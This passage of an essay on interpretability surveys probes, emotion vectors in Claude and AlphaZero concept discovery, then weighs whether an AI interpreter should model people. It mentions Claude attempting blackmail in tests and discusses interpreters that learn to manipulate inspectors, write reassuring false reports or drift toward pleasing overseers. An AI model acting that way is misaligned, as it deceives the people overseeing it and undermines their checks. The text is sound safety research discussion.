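The probes did less well with real people. After six turns of conversation, they were right about the age, gender and education of 19 participants 78% of the time on average. Even when a probe was wrong about a user, it could correctly show how the model represented that user. One man kept getting suggestions for dresses while the probe indicated that he was a woman. When the researchers pushed the activations towards low social class, the chatbot said there were no direct flights to Hawaii, although it had suggested some before.

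*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar et al., 2026) studied 171 emotions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model wrote 1,200 short stories about each emotion, and the researchers subtracted the average activation across all emotions from the average for each one. The resulting vectors differ most along a line that runs from fear and panic to joy and optimism. For 45 emotions that people had rated in an earlier study, positions on this line correlated at 0.81 with how pleasant people considered the emotion, and positions on the next most important line correlated at 0.66 with how intense they considered it. The researchers don't find this surprising, and suspect that much simpler models would show the same pattern. But if somebody had sorted the stories by emotion, an interpreter that had never heard of emotions would have learned a basic fact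 about human psychology.

The interpreter might even partly work out what fear means by itself. In another test, a user reports taking Tylenol and feeling great, and the researchers changed only the dose. In later layers, the vector for "terrified" was more active at 8,000 milligrams than at 1,000. An interpreter that knew pharmacology would know that the larger dose is dangerous. If it also identified the number and the drug, and found the same vector active for other threats to the body, it could reasonably conclude that the vector tracks danger. It still wouldn't know what being afraid is like, or that people hide their fear.

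The emotion vectors also influence behaviour, including how often Claude attempts blackmail in tests. Sofroniew and colleagues therefore say Claude has "functional emotions", but that this doesn't imply it feels anything. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) compares this claim with how emotions work in living things, and considers what it would take for Claude's to serve the same functions. Sofroniew and colleagues found no lasting emotional state in Claude's activations, only representations of whichever emotion matters at that point in the text. An interpreter might therefore learn a lot about how people write about emotions but get a poor idea of how emotions work in people.

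Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, made a language model called Centaur by training Llama 3.1 70B further on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. They then used its activations to predict brain scans of 94 people performing a decision task. A linear regression, fitted to part of each person's scans and tested on the rest, made consistently better predictions from Centaur's activations than from the original Llama's, although Centaur's training included no brain data. In scans of five people reading sentences, Centaur's advantage was very small and not significant in any single layer.

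This doesn't show that Centaur and the brain work alike. A regression can succeed because both carry information about the same thing, such as whether the last choice was rewarded, even if they process it differently. An interpreter without the scans also couldn't have found the match.

Binz and colleagues learned something about people from Centaur's predictions rather than its activations. In one experiment, people chose between two products that four experts of differing reliability had rated good or bad. Another language model, given the data, proposed that people picked the product with more good ratings and consulted the most reliable expert only to break a tie. When the most reliable expert rated only product A good and two less reliable ones rated only product B good, this rule predicted B. Participants sometimes chose A in such cases, and Centaur predicted these exceptions. The researchers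 then replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of the two considerations, which fitted the choices as well as Centaur did. They left the search for further ideas inside Centaur to future studies.

### Learning from a network's insides

Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher, once proposed that people could use advanced AI mainly for this kind of learning. According to Hubinger's *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, developers would train a network only to predict, inspect what it had learned, and use that knowledge to decide what to do. Olah called this microscope AI. A microscope version of Google Translate would give users the system's knowledge of languages instead of translations. Olah doubted that microscopes could compete with AI systems that act for themselves, but he hadn't given up on the idea.

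He also wrote that "understanding your model has to imply understanding the data it works on". If he is right, nobody could fully understand a language model without knowing about the people who wrote its training text. An interpreter that sees only token numbers may be an exception, given the renumbering argument.

The best evidence that experts can learn from a network's internals comes from chess. AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, without any human games, yet *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found many human chess concepts in its activations. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) looked for concepts that human players didn't have.

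AlphaZero chooses a move partly by searching through possible continuations. The researchers compared the continuation it preferred with others it had rejected, and looked for a direction v, with few non-zero entries, such that

v · z_preferred,t ≥ v · z_rejected,t at every step t

where z is the activation for the position after t moves. If AlphaZero prefers a line because it avoids something, the inequality is reversed. Such a direction may represent AlphaZero's reason for preferring the line, but the calculation doesn't give the reason a name.

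The researchers then checked whether they could teach each concept to another network. They collected positions that fitted the direction and chose an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right moves in them. They trained it to imitate the final version on these positions, tested it on new ones, and compared its progress with the progress it made when trained on random positions. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. The researchers rejected 27.1% of the remainder because the directions found in AlphaZero's games described them no better than those found in human games. Fewer than 18 of every 1,000 candidates survived both stages. The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), describes obtaining this knowledge "without a priori knowing what it is or where to start".

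Four grandmasters each tried puzzles based on three or four of the concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

The percentages correspond to 13 correct answers out of 52 before and 24 out of 52 after, and the fourth grandmaster improved by a single puzzle. The new puzzles may have been easier, and there was no comparison group of players who studied ordinary puzzles. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The players' comments are more persuasive. In one puzzle, AlphaZero attacks with a bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreats the bishop to the square where the grandmaster had wanted to put it immediately. After seeing this, the grandmaster explained why the provoked pawn would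 become a weakness. The same player found none of AlphaZero's plans in the first four puzzles for this concept and two in the last four.

The grandmasters could learn from a few examples because they already knew chess very well, and the AI student was an earlier version of its teacher. An interpreter that didn't know about people would be more like someone who studies the solutions without knowing the rules of chess.

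### The case for keeping models of people out

Kumar and Garrabrant argue that people can check an AI's work more reliably if the AI doesn't know how they will judge it. In their example, an AI designs a transit system and people inspect the design. Suppose that 60 of every 100 designs are good, and that inspectors approve 90% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. They approve 54 good designs and 8 bad ones, so 87% of the approved designs are good. If the AI has learned what impresses inspectors, they might approve 80% of the bad designs, or 32, and only 63% of the approved designs would be good.

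Their other main worry is that modelling people is "very close to human manipulation in design space", so a small mistake in building the AI could turn one into the other. Garrabrant later explained that he meant closeness from an overseer's point of view. People might learn to tell whether an AI is thinking about physics or about people, but he has much less hope that they could tell whether an AI thinking about people is helping or manipulating them.

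Rohin Shah of DeepMind agrees that this is a real risk, but objects that keeping the AI ignorant also means giving up a kind of human oversight. People who judge an AI's reasoning as well as its results teach it about themselves, but if they judge only the results, the AI may use reasoning that nobody would have approved. Shah thinks oversight is far more likely to succeed than keeping the AI ignorant. He adds that a much more capable AI might start learning about people anyway, because this would help it gain resources. Garrabrant replies that the two dangers are different in kind, and that researchers should work on both because no existing plan satisfies him.

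Shah also thinks that how much an AI models people depends mainly on its task. Interpreting a language model is an awkward case because, although one can check many of the interpreter's claims by measurement, such as ablation, without asking for anyone's opinion, much of what it studies is a model of people. How much it learns about people, and how they can oversee it, therefore depends on what they show and tell it.

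### An interpreter with only weights and token numbers

This interpreter could find a direction, perhaps one representing the user's social class, that stays much the same throughout a conversation and affects many different answers. It might also work out that two sources take turns producing the tokens. But it would not know that one source was a person or that the direction was related to money.

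The interpreter could still learn something useful for manipulation. Suppose token 5021 means "yes". From enough conversations in token numbers, the interpreter could learn which sequences from one speaker usually lead the other to reply with 5021. It would then have learned something about persuasion without identifying it as persuasion. To exploit this, it would need a goal that this reply served and a way to send tokens to people. Its operators could prevent it from sending tokens to people by letting it report only feature numbers and measurements.

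An interpreter with these limits could decompose a model, compare versions of it and flag unusual computation. Kumar and Garrabrant's argument applies most strongly here, because an interpreter that doesn't know what reassures people can't easily write a false report to reassure them. Shah's objection is somewhat weaker, since people can check the reports by measurement, but they would still have little control over how the interpreter reasons.

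The arrangement assumes that the interpreter won't decipher the tokens, but nobody has tested how much a highly capable system could decipher if it started with only science. It also assumes that someone can build a capable interpreter from scientific material that contains little about people. Shah doubts that AI can learn to reason well about science in general without learning from how people reason. Kumar and Garrabrant themselves warn that even abstract puzzles contain some information about whoever designed them.

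### An interpreter that can read the text

An interpreter that can read is no longer human-blind. It could learn things from the model's activations that readers rarely notice, such as which remarks reveal someone's education. An AI would then be using the language model as a microscope to study people. It could also label features and audit the model for hidden objectives.

By Kumar and Garrabrant's reasoning, this is the most dangerous of the arrangements. To explain how a chatbot flatters its users, the interpreter would have to learn how to flatter them. People would then have to trust its reports about deception even though it knew how to deceive. But they could keep the kind of oversight Shah wants, correcting its reasoning as much as they liked, because it would have little ignorance left to protect.

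An interpreter's operators might try to limit what it learned about people by showing it only a few short passages for each feature. But twenty passages of 50 words for each of 16,384 features come to about 16 million words, about as long as 160 novels. Nobody knows how much text an AI would need before it could manipulate people, or whether careful selection could leave out the passages that would help it most.

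### An interpreter that passes features to people

An interpreter could also work only with numbers, choosing features by numerical tests and leaving people to read the passages and name the features. The closest precedent is the chess study, in which software found and filtered the directions and people interpreted them.

If people never responded to the interpreter, it could learn about them only from the numbers. But they would probably want to tell it where to look next. Suppose they mark ten of 1,000 features as worth pursuing. Their selection carries only about 80 bits of information, roughly as much as ten characters of plain text, but from it the interpreter learns which parts of the model matter to people and can look for what those parts have in common. After enough rounds of this feedback, it would have something close to label access.

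People could also accidentally train the interpreter to please them. If they kept adjusting it whenever its reports looked wrong, they would gradually favour versions whose reports looked right. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this pressure to be weaker than in an AI that models human approval directly, but not to disappear. Adjusting the interpreter only when its measurements were wrong would reduce the problem, but it would give up the oversight that Shah values.

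This arrangement could help find deception or a hidden objective if the right features reached people who could recognize them. That is harder to ensure than in chess. Schut and colleagues could test whether a student had learned a concept by comparing its moves with AlphaZero's, and a grandmaster could follow a line of play to see why it was good. A feature for deception has no such standard, and nobody has shown that numerical tests would rank it above thousands of harmless features. People's time is also limited, and even the grandmasters studied only three or four concepts each.
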